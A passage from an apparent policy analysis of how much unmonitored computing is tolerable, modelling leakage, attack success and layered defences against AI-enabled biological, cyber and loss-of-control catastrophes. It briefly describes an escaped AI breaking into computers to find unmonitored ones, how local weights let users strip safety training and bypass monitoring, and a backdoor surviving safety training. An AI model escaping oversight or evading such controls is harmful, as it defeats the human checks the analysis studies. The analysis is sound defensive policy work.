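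The incident suggests that the amount of computation can matter even after somebody has the weights, but it does not show that an attacker needs 700 agents. Many of the agents may have repeated each other's work, and a patient attacker could run a few at a time for longer. A small cluster will not be enough if the worst attacks require hundreds of agents to work together quickly, but it might be if a few agents could do the same over several weeks.

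### From a design to a weapon

A biological or nuclear attack also requires physical work. Nielsen recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American nuclear weapons designer, refused to describe in full how to build a crude bomb because he believed it could be very simple. Even with a simple design, terrorists would still need plutonium, and better software would not remove that obstacle unless it found an easier way to produce the material.

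This kind of protection may be weaker for pathogens, because they reproduce and many laboratories already have the equipment. The obstacle is more often skill, since a beginner has to carry out delicate procedures, notice when something has gone wrong and work out why. A capable model might help with all of this, so the question is how much it would help in the laboratory.

Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial reported in February 2026. They asked 153 novices to carry out laboratory tasks, some with the help of AI models from mid-2025 and some without. In the group with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the group without it.

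The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help at all. If the groups were roughly equal in size, about four people succeeded with AI and five without, so a different outcome for one or two people could have reversed the result. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from 9 percentage points fewer successes to 6 points more. An increase of 6 points would mean that AI had nearly doubled the success rate. The researchers would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling.

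The models in the trial are also out of date. Given the lags above, open models matched the leading systems of mid-2025 by early 2026 at the latest, and both have improved since. A newer model might give better advice or interpret photographs of a failed experiment more reliably. The trial measured beginners, and their average result is a poor guide to how someone with a few years of training who lacks one or two crucial skills would do, though that person may be the most dangerous user.

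Even a large effect in the laboratory would not show that one machine is enough. Someone who completes a standard sequence of laboratory tasks still has to obtain the right materials, produce something that spreads, and release it without getting caught. One machine is therefore enough for a biological attack only if the model removes nearly all the difficulty an attacker faces.

### Which condition is closest

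Running a dangerous model that somebody else trained is the closest of the three to becoming possible on an unmonitored machine. If a cluster of 16 H100s or even fewer counts as a machine, the hardware is already sufficient, but there is not yet a downloadable model that could cause a catastrophe. Training such a model from scratch on the same cluster is probably years away. Smaller machines may already be able to produce a harmful design, but the evidence so far suggests that most of the work would remain.

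If an open model could cause a catastrophe, every cluster able to run it, including small ones, would immediately have to be found. Home graphics cards might become a similar concern a year or two later.

For cyberattacks, a convincing test would have an open model running on no more than 16 H100s try to break into a realistic network with active defenders. If it repeatedly completed the whole attack without expert help, it would have overcome the obstacle that stopped GLM-5.2. Researchers would still need to determine whether such attacks could cause a catastrophe or only expensive damage. The same result on one home graphics card would extend the argument to ordinary computers.

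For biology, researchers could repeat the laboratory trial with current open models and several hundred participants in each group, including some who already have basic training. If participants with AI succeeded several times as often as those without it, the number of people capable of an attack could grow quickly, and every machine able to run the model would matter more. If a trial of that size again found little difference, the case for near-total coverage would have to rest on cyberattacks, loss of control, or models that do not yet exist.

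## How much leakage is tolerable

Oversight will never reach every capable machine, so governments would have to decide how many unwatched machines they can tolerate. That number depends on how many people try to cause a catastrophe, how easily they can find an unwatched machine, and how often an attempt on such a machine succeeds. Missing one machine in a hundred could be nearly harmless or disastrous, depending on these three factors.

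### Attempts, leakage and success

Let *A* be the number of attempts that people make worldwide each year. Let *g* be effective leakage, the chance that a person determined to misuse the capability gets hold of a device that oversight misses. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt on such a device ends in catastrophe. This last figure includes everything that has to go right after the computing, such as laboratory work. If oversight always stops an attempt on a covered machine, each attempt succeeds with probability *g* × *s*, and the expected number of successes a year is

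λ = *A* × *g* × *s*

If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *gs*)ᴬ, which is close to e^(−λ) when *gs* is small. The yearly risk of at least one success is therefore about 1 − e^(−λ).

For illustration, take Bostrom's apocalyptic residual of one person in a million, or 8,000 people. Suppose 1 percent of them try each year, so *A* is 80. The table shows the yearly risk if one in ten attempts on an unwatched machine succeeds, and if one in a thousand does.

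| Effective leakage | Yearly risk if *s* is 10% | Yearly risk if *s* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.97% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 98% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 55% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 0.08% |
| 1 in 8,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |

If one attempt in ten succeeds, covering half the opportunities barely lowers the risk. The expected number of successes a year, λ, falls from eight to four, but one success is enough. The risk starts to fall quickly only once λ drops below about one, which here requires effective leakage below one in eight. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, λ is only 0.08 even without oversight. For values this small, 1 − e^(−λ) almost equals λ, so halving the leakage halves the risk.

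Someone who wants to hold the yearly risk to 0.1 percent can therefore tolerate effective leakage of about one in 80 if attempts rarely succeed, but only one in 8,000 if they often do. Tests of current AI models are far from settling which value of *s* is right. Even a limit of 0.1 percent may not be strict enough. It adds up to about 10 percent over a century, and if the catastrophe killed 15 percent of humanity, Bostrom's minimum for devastation, it would mean 1.2 million expected deaths a year.

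Partial coverage looks better when total damage grows with the number of successes. In the easy nuclear weapons scenario, each success destroys one city, and losing four cities a year is much better than losing eight. The expected number of successes always falls in proportion to effective leakage, but the chance of avoiding them altogether stays low until leakage is very small.

### Why a count of devices misleads

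Governments would find it easiest to report the share of devices they cover, but effective leakage can be very different from the share they miss. Suppose oversight covers 99 percent of capable machines, and an attacker can try 100 at random by borrowing, buying or breaking into them. The chance that all 100 are covered is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, so the attacker has a 63 percent chance of finding an uncovered one. In the example where one attempt in ten succeeds, the yearly risk is then over 99 percent, not the 7.7 percent you would get by assuming 1 percent leakage.

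With 99.99 percent of machines covered, the same attacker finds a gap only 1 percent of the time. Reducing effective leakage to one in 8,000 would require oversight to miss no more than about one machine in 800,000, or 1,250 out of a billion capable machines.

A real attacker would search selectively rather than at random, perhaps by traveling to a country that has refused to take part or finding a dealer who sells unregistered machines. A single dealer with a few dozen computers could push effective leakage close to 100 percent for everyone who knows about him, while barely changing the global count of unwatched devices. The count can also overstate the risk, because an attacker would have no practical way to use many of those devices, which would sit in locked offices or belong to people who never lend or sell them.

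How much leakage is tolerable also depends on whether trying a covered machine can get an attacker caught. An attacker who is merely refused can move on to the next machine, but if refusals sometimes lead to arrest, the attacker may be caught before finding an unwatched one. Let *l* be the share of machines that oversight misses and *d* the chance that a try on a covered machine gets the attacker caught. An attacker who keeps trying until caught or successful finds an unwatched machine with probability *l* / (*l* + (1 − *l*)*d*). With 1 percent of machines unwatched, that is 50 percent if *d* is 1 percent, 9 percent if *d* is 10 percent, and 2 percent if *d* is 50 percent. Investigating blocked attempts can therefore do as much for safety as covering more machines.

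Multiplying averages can also understate the risk, because the people who are best at finding an unwatched machine are probably also best at using it. Suppose 72 of the 80 yearly attempts come from novices, who have a 5 percent chance of finding a machine and a 5 percent chance of succeeding with it. The other eight come from experts, who have a 55 percent chance of each. Effective leakage and the success rate both average 10 percent, which would suggest a yearly risk of 55 percent. But the experts alone would succeed an average of 2.4 times a year, and the true risk is 93 percent.

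*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI, makes a similar correction. It estimates separately how often attackers would succeed in the laboratory and how often they would overcome practical obstacles such as staying hidden from the police. After reviewers pointed out that the same people tend to be good at both, Righetti raised the estimated chance of overcoming the practical obstacles, because only attackers who had already succeeded in the laboratory would face them.

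Leakage may also come all at once. If someone discovers a flaw in the oversight software, every machine that runs it could become usable on the same day. If oversight worked perfectly in 99 years out of 100 and failed everywhere in the other, average effective leakage would again be 1 percent. In the example with frequent success, the yearly risk would be about 1 percent instead of 7.7 percent, because all the attempts that get through would fall in the same year. But there would probably be about eight successes in that year, so a society that could survive one disaster but not eight would prefer steady leakage.

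### When nobody knows how many attackers it takes

Bostrom estimates that when nobody knows how destructive a new technology will be, halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 percent.

Bostrom defines devastation as about 1.2 billion deaths. If a new technology let an average person kill a million people, some 1,200 people would have to use it before civilization was devastated. If it let one person kill ten million, 120 users would be enough, and at a hundred million, 12. If it let one person kill everyone, one user would be enough. Bostrom suggests treating these possibilities as roughly equally likely, which means spreading the probability evenly over factors of ten (a log-uniform distribution).

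Civilization is devastated if the number of people who would act, *N*, is at least as large as the number required, *M*. Halving *N* prevents this only if *M* lies between *N*/2 and *N*. Otherwise, either *N*/2 people are still enough or *N* was already too small. The interval from *N*/2 to *N* spans a factor of two, which is log₁₀ 2, or 0.30, of an order of magnitude. If the probability for *M* is spread evenly on a log scale over three orders of magnitude, the interval contains 0.30/3, or 10 percent, of it. Over four orders it contains 7.5 percent, and over six it contains 5 percent.

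Bostrom applies this reasoning only to people's motives, but it also applies to leakage. Halving effective leakage also halves the number of people who succeed, so on the same assumptions it would prevent devastation in only 5 to 10 percent of cases. Reducing leakage by a factor of *k* would prevent devastation in a fraction of cases equal to log₁₀ *k* divided by the number of orders of magnitude the uncertainty spans. If devastation were certain without oversight, cutting effective leakage to 1 percent would prevent it in two-thirds of cases when the uncertainty spans three orders of magnitude, and in one-third when it spans six.

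The result is similar when one success is enough but nobody knows λ. Suppose that without oversight λ could lie anywhere between 0.001 and 1,000, again with probability spread evenly over factors of ten. The yearly risk, averaged over that range, is 54 percent. Effective leakage of 50 percent lowers it to 49 percent, leakage of 10 percent to 38 percent, leakage of 1 percent to 21 percent, and leakage of 0.1 percent to 6 percent.

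For someone this uncertain, covering a given share of the opportunities removes a much smaller share of the risk, but still a useful amount. Each tenfold reduction in leakage lowers the risk by 15 to 17 percentage points. Cutting leakage from 100 percent to 10 percent therefore helps about as much as cutting it from 10 percent to 1 percent, and would presumably be much easier.

All these results depend on the width of the range, and nobody has good grounds for choosing a particular width. Bostrom says only that such a distribution is arguably the right one. Someone with evidence that λ is below 0.1 even without oversight should expect the risk to fall almost in proportion to leakage, while someone convinced that λ is in the hundreds should expect no benefit from a modest improvement.

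### Published models of the same kind

Several researchers have built models with much the same structure, mostly about biological attacks. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos asked how long a civilization would last once many of its members could end it. His model uses only two quantities. *E* is the number of people, groups or states that control the means of destruction, and *P* is the yearly chance that each of them uses those means. The chance of surviving *y* years is (1 − *P*) raised to the power *Ey*, and the median survival time is about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years.

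The product *E* × *P* equals λ. Oversight of computers would work by reducing *E*, the number of people who have both the capability and an unwatched machine to use it on. Sotos assumes that the technology never fails once someone triggers it, so any chance of failure has to be included in *E* or *P*.

To gauge how large *E* might become, Sotos counted the author names on scientific articles about genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015. He found more than 1.5 million, almost 180,000 of which appeared on five or more articles. If a discovery gave just 10,000 people the means to end civilization, and each had a yearly chance of one in ten million of using it, the risk would reach 1 percent within ten years. With a million people, keeping the risk that low would require each person's yearly chance to stay below one in a billion, which Sotos doubts human nature allows.

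The example with 80 attempts a year and a 10 percent success rate gives eight successes a year among eight billion people, or one per billion. The yearly risk of at least one success is nearly 100 percent only because everyone has access. If only a million of these people had the capability, with the same motives, the risk would be 0.1 percent. Even a society that could do nothing about motives or defences could therefore greatly reduce its risk by limiting how many people have a working machine.

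Sotos also shows that a median survival time of 600 years falls to about 190 if *E* grows by 1 percent a year. The number of people with a capable computer could grow much faster than that as the computation required falls, so a level of leakage that is tolerable this year may soon be too high.

Sotos says that civilization does worse than his formula predicts if *P* varies around an average. This is true when *P* differs from person to person, especially if somebody learns the technology in order to use it. But if the average itself is uncertain, accounting for that uncertainty raises the estimated chance of survival, because the danger is slight in some of the possible cases. That is why the average risk in the log-uniform example is 54 percent, even though the average λ over the same range is about 72.

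Righetti uses a longer chain of factors and tries to estimate each from case studies, surveys and interviews. The report concerns individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could currently engineer a virus for this purpose, and that the yearly chance of such a person trying is between 0.01 and 0.3 per million, depending on education. Those rates are at least as high as the one in the example, where 80 attempts among eight billion people come to 0.01 per million. The total number of attempts is far smaller because so few people have the skills.

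Righetti then supposes that AI coaching lets another 10 percent of science graduates do the laboratory work, and that AI also helps them plan. The number of capable people rises to about 981,000, and the yearly risk of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent. Six experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model, and their median estimate of the risk with AI was 0.6 percent. Righetti's 90 percent interval for that risk runs from 0.15 percent to 13 percent.

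When the yearly risk is about 1 percent, partial coverage reduces the risk added by AI almost in proportion to the share of would-be attackers it keeps from getting AI help. If that share were nine out of ten, and everything else stayed the same, the total risk would fall from 1.0 percent to about 0.24 percent. A risk of 0.15 percent exists without the AI, so on these estimates even perfect oversight of computers would not meet a target of 0.1 percent.

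The epidemics in Righetti's model are also much smaller than the catastrophes in the argument for near-total coverage. The model includes any attack that kills at least 10,000 people, and its central estimate for an attack that takes off is 2.5 million deaths, about a five-hundredth of what Bostrom calls devastation. An attack on Bostrom's scale would be less likely, perhaps much less.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives a still more reassuring figure by extrapolating from past attacks with chemical and biological weapons. Attacks that killed ten times as many people were about three times rarer. If that pattern continued indefinitely, an attack would have about a 14 in a million chance of killing more than five billion people. With one attack a year, the risk of such an attack would stay below 0.1 percent even without any oversight. The paper calls this extrapolation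 naive. The extrapolation also assumes that future attackers have roughly the same means as past ones.

Writers disagree about why there have been few attacks. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes the small number mostly to technical difficulty and holds that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if they could. Righetti reports that almost all the experts interviewed thought the motive was exceptionally rare, though several could imagine an attempt once in a generation. If technical difficulty has been the obstacle, *A* will rise as AI removes it.

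### How many steps an attacker has to complete

The number of steps in an attack affects who is likely to carry it out. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) model a biological attack as a series of steps that an attacker must complete in order. They assume that a few actors are very powerful and a great many are weak, and that an actor's chance of completing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve.

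Suppose an expert completes each step 90 percent of the time and a novice 30 percent, and that novices outnumber experts by 100 to one. With five steps, an expert succeeds 59 percent of the time and a novice 0.24 percent, so the experts as a group still cause more than twice as many disasters. With two steps, the novices cause 11 times as many as the experts. *Who Should We Fear More* finds more generally that a powerful actor is the most likely perpetrator, but that weak actors quickly overtake powerful ones as the number of steps falls.

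AI could take over some of the steps needed to develop a dangerous capability and make others easier. While many steps remain, most of the danger comes from states and large organisations, which can build their own unmonitored clusters however closely home computers are watched. When only a few steps remain, most of the danger comes from the large number of people with ordinary equipment, so coverage of ordinary machines begins to matter.

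Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, replies that the hardest step by far in developing a new biological agent is finding out whether it will spread in the outside world. Developers cannot calculate this and can learn it only through slow, expensive testing. He thinks neither biotechnology nor AI makes this much easier, because the missing information is about the environment, not the agent. In his view, people with few resources cannot create a novel agent capable of a global catastrophe, so governments should look for large weapons programmes instead of restricting access for everyone.

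If Montague is right, *s* is close to zero for individuals, and very high leakage among home computers would be tolerable, at least for this threat. But he says he is reasoning without empirical data. His argument is also mainly about new agents, while Righetti's central estimate is about synthesizing known viruses. Montague expects known diseases to be easier to contain, because doctors already understand them and may have vaccines.

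### Why nuclear inspectors can tolerate small losses

Nuclear inspections also leave gaps, but missing a few grams of material usually does little harm because a bomb needs kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. Inspectors at a facility aim to establish that nobody has diverted that much over an accounting period.

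Tolerable leakage is an absolute amount, not a percentage. If a plant handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 0.1 percent in its accounts would be enough to hide 8 kg, a full significant quantity. A thief could also take a little at a time, which the IAEA calls protracted diversion, so inspectors have to add up small discrepancies as well as look for large ones.

AI chips resemble plutonium as long as a dangerous system needs many of them. If training one takes 1,000 chips, then 1,000 unwatched chips with separate owners can't be used to train one until somebody brings them together. The draft agreement's limit of 16 H100s works like a significant quantity, and its ban on linking small clusters guards against protracted diversion. The significant quantity falls as training requires less computation. Once it reaches one chip, each of the 1,000 owners could train a dangerous system.

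For a model that runs on common hardware, the tolerable number of stolen copies is close to zero, because a thief can make any number of further copies from one. The theft also leaves the original in place, so inspectors cannot discover it by checking the stock. By contrast, a thief who takes 8 kg of plutonium has enough for one bomb and leaves the plant 8 kg short.

Nuclear inspectors can also accept some uncertainty because inspections are meant to deter diversion as well as detect it. The IAEA's targets for the probability of detecting a diversion can be well below 100 percent, since a government with a lot to lose may be deterred by even a moderate chance of exposure. The apocalyptic residual would not be deterred, so detection helps only if it comes early enough to stop the attempt.

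Advisers proposed the nuclear detection goals in 1977 as provisional planning guidelines, not requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Nobody derived them from an estimate of how much risk the world should accept. Governments that set a leakage target for computers would probably have to start the same way.

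### Careless users and escaped systems

The figures so far concern only people who want to cause destruction. For loss of control, *A* also includes everyone who runs a dangerous system without adequate precautions, and there could be far more of them. Sotos's model allows for this because *P* covers unintended triggers, including incompetence and poor design.

Suppose people run a powerful model carelessly a million times a year, and each run has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. Without oversight, the expected number of catastrophes per year (λ) is 1, and the yearly risk is 63 percent. Covering 99 percent of machines cuts that risk to 1 percent. Coverage works well here because careless users run the model on the machine they have instead of looking for an unwatched one, so effective leakage is roughly the share of machines that oversight misses.

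But the runs may not be independent, because every copy of a model has the same weights and probably the same faults. Suppose instead that there is a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous, causing a catastrophe in one careless run out of a hundred, and a 90 percent chance that it is harmless. If it is dangerous, a million careless runs would produce 10,000 expected catastrophes. Covering 99 percent of machines would still leave 100, so the overall risk would stay at 10 percent. Even 99.99 percent coverage would leave one expected catastrophe and lower the overall risk only to about 6 percent. In this case it would be far more useful to find out whether the model is dangerous before anyone releases it.

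A system that escapes would then behave more like the determined attacker than the careless user. If it could break into computers over the internet, it might try millions of them, not 100. Even 99.9999 percent coverage would leave 1,000 of a billion machines unmonitored. Sotos notes that *A*, his count of dangerous actors, could include machine intelligences. Each escaped copy would add to that count, so *A* could grow after the first failure.

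### What could be measured

Nobody has a reliable figure for any of the three inputs. The 80 attempts a year in the example are a guess. Righetti's estimates draw on more evidence, but the experts surveyed about laboratory success disagreed by several orders of magnitude. Security agencies may also have unpublished information about motives. For loss of control, *s* depends on the behaviour of systems that do not yet exist.

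Effective leakage is the easiest of the three to test. Righetti recommends realistic trials of how well suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA, and governments could test computer oversight the same way by paying people to try to obtain an unwatched machine. If the tolerable leakage were one in 80, about 240 consecutive failed attempts would show with 95 percent confidence that the system met the standard. If it were one in 8,000, the test would need about 24,000. The testers would also have to be as resourceful as the people the system is meant to stop, or the result would be weak evidence about effective leakage.

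## Whether layers of partial measures still reduce the risk

Governments can reduce the risk without finding more computers by making attacks from unwatched machines less likely to succeed. In the example with 80 attempts a year, the yearly risk is still 55 percent if oversight lets one determined attacker in ten reach an unwatched machine and one in ten of those attempts succeeds. But an attacker with a working model may still have to buy genetic material, break into a network whose owner keeps it up to date, or start an outbreak that nobody notices in time. Defence in depth means placing several protective layers in sequence, so that harm requires all of them to fail.

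### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, sort protective measures by the stage at which they act. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from growing to a global scale, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from wiping out humanity. The chance that a particular danger causes extinction is then

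chance that prevention fails × chance that response then fails × chance that resilience then fails

The chance that every layer fails is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that each later layer fails given that the earlier ones already have. This product is correct even if the layers share a weakness. Measuring each layer separately and multiplying the results is a mistake unless the layers fail independently.

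Halving any one of the three chances halves the product. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which chance is easiest to halve, not which can fall by the most percentage points. Cutting one layer's chance of failure from 10 percent to 5 helps as much as cutting another's from 80 percent to 40. Some layers are hardly worth funding. For example, little can stop the damage from a large asteroid strike from becoming global, so it makes more sense to spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. When each layer has a decent chance of working and the budget is large, they recommend spending on all three, because the cheap improvements to any one layer soon run out.

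Only prevention and response can avert a disaster of the size Bostrom calls devastation. Resilience in this narrow sense begins to matter after the disaster has become global, when more than a billion people may already have died.

### What two more layers add

With effective leakage at 10 percent, λ is 0.8 successes a year. Now add a layer that stops 90 percent of the attempts that would have succeeded, and another that stops 80 percent of the rest. The first might be screening of DNA orders and the second a fast response to outbreaks. The expected number of successes a year becomes

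λ = 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.016

and the yearly risk falls from 55 percent to 1.6 percent.

To get the same result from coverage alone, governments would have to close off 99.8 percent of attackers' opportunities. If an attacker can try 100 machines at random, oversight could miss no more than about one machine in 50,000. With the two extra layers, it could miss about one in 950, which is still demanding but far easier to achieve, and neither added layer has to be close to perfect.

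Even so, a yearly risk of 1.6 percent is 16 times the 0.1 percent target used earlier. Reaching the target would take another layer that cuts the remaining risk by about 94 percent, or large improvements in the existing layers.

### When layers fail together

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth." It estimates the share of attacks that get past every layer by multiplying together the shares that each layer misses, then corrects the result wherever the layers do not fail independently.

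How much layered measures reduce the risk can depend heavily on whether they fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is 10 percent, the same as with a single technique.

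In the running example, even a small overlap in what defeats the two added layers more than triples the yearly risk. Suppose 5 percent of attempts defeat both layers for a common reason, and the layers work as before against the other 95 percent. Then λ is 0.8 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02), or about 0.055, and the yearly risk is 5.4 percent instead of 1.6 percent. Improving the layers without fixing the shared weakness could not bring the risk below 3.9 percent, because λ would still be 0.04 even if they stopped all the other attempts.

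| Layers added to 10% effective leakage | λ | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 55% |
| Two layers that fail independently | 0.016 | 1.6% |
| The same two, with 5% of attempts defeating both | 0.055 | 5.4% |
| A third that stops 90% but has the same weakness | 0.042 | 4.1% |
| A third that stops only 50% but fails independently | 0.028 | 2.7% |

The last two rows are alternatives. A mediocre third layer with a different weakness reduces the risk more than an excellent one that has the same weakness as the first two. Dung and Mai similarly think that AI safety research should often prioritize techniques that fail under different conditions over more reliable ones that fail alongside the rest.

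Layers can fail together when one event damages several of them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at one airport diverted planes to another, where congestion forced them to taxi and take off along the same route, and two collided on the runway. They also warn against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer.

With AI, possession of the weights is a common cause of this kind. A developer might count safety training, a filter on the model's answers and the monitoring of customers' accounts as three layers. Someone who runs a downloaded copy at home can often undo the training, and bypasses the filter and the monitoring entirely. All three layers then fail together, so an estimate of their combined strength on the developer's servers mostly doesn't apply to an unwatched machine.

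Several kinds of safety training can also fail at the same time, even if nobody steals or modifies the model. Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues planted a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave. Three standard kinds of safety training could fail to remove it, even when combined.

### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order for laboratories can check each order and each customer. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* argues that securing DNA synthesis would close off a key path from near-term AI capabilities to global catastrophe. Bostrom would go further and have a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone, so that nobody needed their own synthesis machine.

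Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded that nearly all the screening practices in use in October 2023 failed to reject their test orders, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC). Several newer tools try to predict what a sequence would do, so they depend less on its resemblance to a known pathogen. Their makers claim that the tools can handle sequences designed by AI.

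A more recent study led by Microsoft gives that claim some support. The team used AI to generate more than 76,000 variants of dangerous proteins, which commercial screening software detected poorly. After the team privately warned the industry, some suppliers improved their software and overall detection rose to about 97 percent, according to Particle.news' *AI-Designed Sequences Expose Screening Weaknesses as Stanford Validates Bacteriophage Genomes*.

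That is better than the 90 percent in the example, but the study tested software against a set of sequences, whereas the example needs the share of real attackers whom screening would stop. The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so they could not confirm which of the missed variants would have worked. Screening's effective leakage also depends on how buyers choose a company. If companies that screen well handled 80 percent of the market, they would stop about 78 percent of dangerous orders placed at random, but far fewer from a buyer who looked for a careless company.

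*End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, from the American engineering-biology research consortium EBRC, describes a test that would come closer to the right figure. A team would send sequences and invented customer profiles through companies' normal ordering systems, which would test the staff and procedures as well as the software.

### Keeping weights in and chips in view

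Limits on the release of weights act much earlier. An attacker who cannot obtain a dangerous model has to train one or do without. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades this and other measures by technological readiness. A ban on releasing dangerous models gets the highest grade because it faces no technological hurdle. Protecting weights from theft gets a medium grade because it would take significant effort. Models that run only on particular hardware, or that nobody can retrain for harmful purposes, get the lowest grade, which is for ideas without a working prototype.

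This layer stops nearly all attempts until the weights leak, and almost none afterwards. If the chance of a leak were 20 percent a year, the layer would have only a 33 percent chance of lasting five years. It also depends on the least careful of the leading developers. Open models already match closed ones after roughly four to eight months, so restraint by some developers delays access by only about that long if others keep publishing their weights.

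Chip tracking is also partly ready. Peter Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to following chips from manufacturer to buyer. But they give the lowest grade to chips that securely report their own location and to monitoring or restricting consumer computers.

Such tracking is more likely to catch large violations than small ones. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors thoroughly test one in every thousand finished devices to catch any that were secretly altered during production. The chance of testing at least one of *n* altered devices is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63 percent for 1,000 altered devices, under 10 percent for 100, and 1 percent for ten. They would combine this with checks at other stages, and regard the result as several largely independent layers of detection.

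Those checks could make it risky to build a secret cluster of thousands of chips. They would do much less to protect a finished model, because an attacker might need to compromise only one device to extract the weights.

### Six ways to check on a rival

States that distrust each other would need different layers, ones that let each check whether the other is following agreed rules. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to do this. They designed these methods for activities that use thousands of advanced chips over several months, and think only two of the six might work for small clusters.

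| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | Might it reach small clusters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of what they run | Technical problems remain, and old chips may need replacing | Yes |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with declared uses | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Yes |
| Analog sensors | Meters check that declared work accounts for all the computing | Small uses can hide within the margin of error | Unlikely |
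| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Those involved may be few and loyal | Unlikely |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie successfully | Unlikely |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Third parties cannot easily confirm the findings | Unlikely |

If each of the six layers independently had an even chance of catching a violation, together they would miss one violation in 64. The two that might reach small clusters would miss one in four. The first figure is probably too optimistic, because a government that runs a secret project with a few loyal employees weakens whistleblowing and interviews at the same time. Baker and colleagues also expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress on them. The layers that rely on people could start much sooner.

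Extra layers multiply the protection along a single route to disaster, but an attacker who can choose between routes will take the least protected one. Baker and colleagues divide the task into four claims that inspectors have to verify: that a state has described its computing accurately, that the described uses follow the rules, that its known clusters do no other large-scale work, and that it has no hidden clusters. A state that wants to cheat will choose the claim that inspectors check least well, so ten layers of monitoring at a known data centre would be worth little if nobody were looking for hidden ones.

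Bostrom maintains his general argument but accepts that targeted measures can provide partial protection against a limited set of dangerous technologies. DNA screening, for example, protects against attacks that need synthetic DNA, but not against an unforeseen invention that needs only glass and a battery. People who know which few dangers matter most can rely on layers of such measures much more than people worried about dangers nobody has thought of.

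### Outbreaks and software fixes

Early outbreak detection is valuable because it allows a response to begin while fewer people are infected. In the earlier example, an attack infects 100 people and the number doubles weekly. If an effective response begins after 12 weeks, about 410,000 people are already infected, compared with about 26,000 after eight weeks. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend detecting damage early and keeping plans and staff ready so that the response can begin soon after the alarm. They also note that a pathogen with a long incubation period can spread widely before anyone detects it.

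Early detection does not ensure that an outbreak is contained, however. Doctors recognised COVID-19 within weeks of the first known cases, and it still spread around the world. Better detection alone would therefore not justify the 80 percent in the example. Governments would also have to act on an early and uncertain warning, and have the equipment and authority to contain the outbreak.

Installing software fixes works differently because it protects one machine at a time. If 95 percent of machines have the fix, an attack that exploits the flaw can reach only the other 5 percent. The damage may also fall by about 95 percent, unless the unprotected machines include those that run a power grid. This layer is weakest just after a fix comes out, when attackers can use the fix to build attacks like those Lee reported. AISI's results do not show how much an active defence would add, because its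 simulated network had no defenders.

Of these five layers, only DNA screening has a measured success rate near the figures in the example, and that rate covers one part of the process. The example therefore illustrates how much good layers could achieve and is not an estimate of what the existing ones do.

### What delay is worth

Partial measures only need to work until something better is available, so the relevant risk is the total over the years of waiting. If the yearly rate of catastrophes, λ, stays constant, the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−λ*t*).

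| Situation | λ | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% effective leakage alone | 0.8 | 55% | 98% | 99.97% | Over 99.99% |
| Two layers, 5% shared failure | 0.055 | 5.4% | 24% | 42% | 94% |
| Two independent layers | 0.016 | 1.6% | 7.7% | 15% | 55% |

If a vaccine platform or some other strong defence will be ready in ten years, two independent layers cut the risk of disaster over that period from near certainty to about 15 percent, which is still terrible. Over 50 years, however, the cumulative risk with both layers equals the risk of a single year without them.

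Delaying the danger, like speeding up the defence, reduces the risk by shortening the period of exposure. Suppose restrictions on research postponed the capability by six years while the defence still arrived in ten. People would be exposed for four years, and the total risk would fall from 15 percent to about 6. This is the value of what Toner calls an adaptation buffer. If the restrictions also delayed the defence by six years, the period of exposure would be as long as before. Bostrom points out that many people would still prefer the disaster to come later, when they and those they love may no longer be alive.

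Bostrom adds that even if a protective technology arrives after the danger, a shorter gap between the two gives other measures, or luck, a better chance of lasting until it arrives. Baker and colleagues doubt that states can forever prevent violations that involve a fixed amount of computing power. They would use verification to ensure that people understand the newest capabilities and apply them to defence before those capabilities spread.

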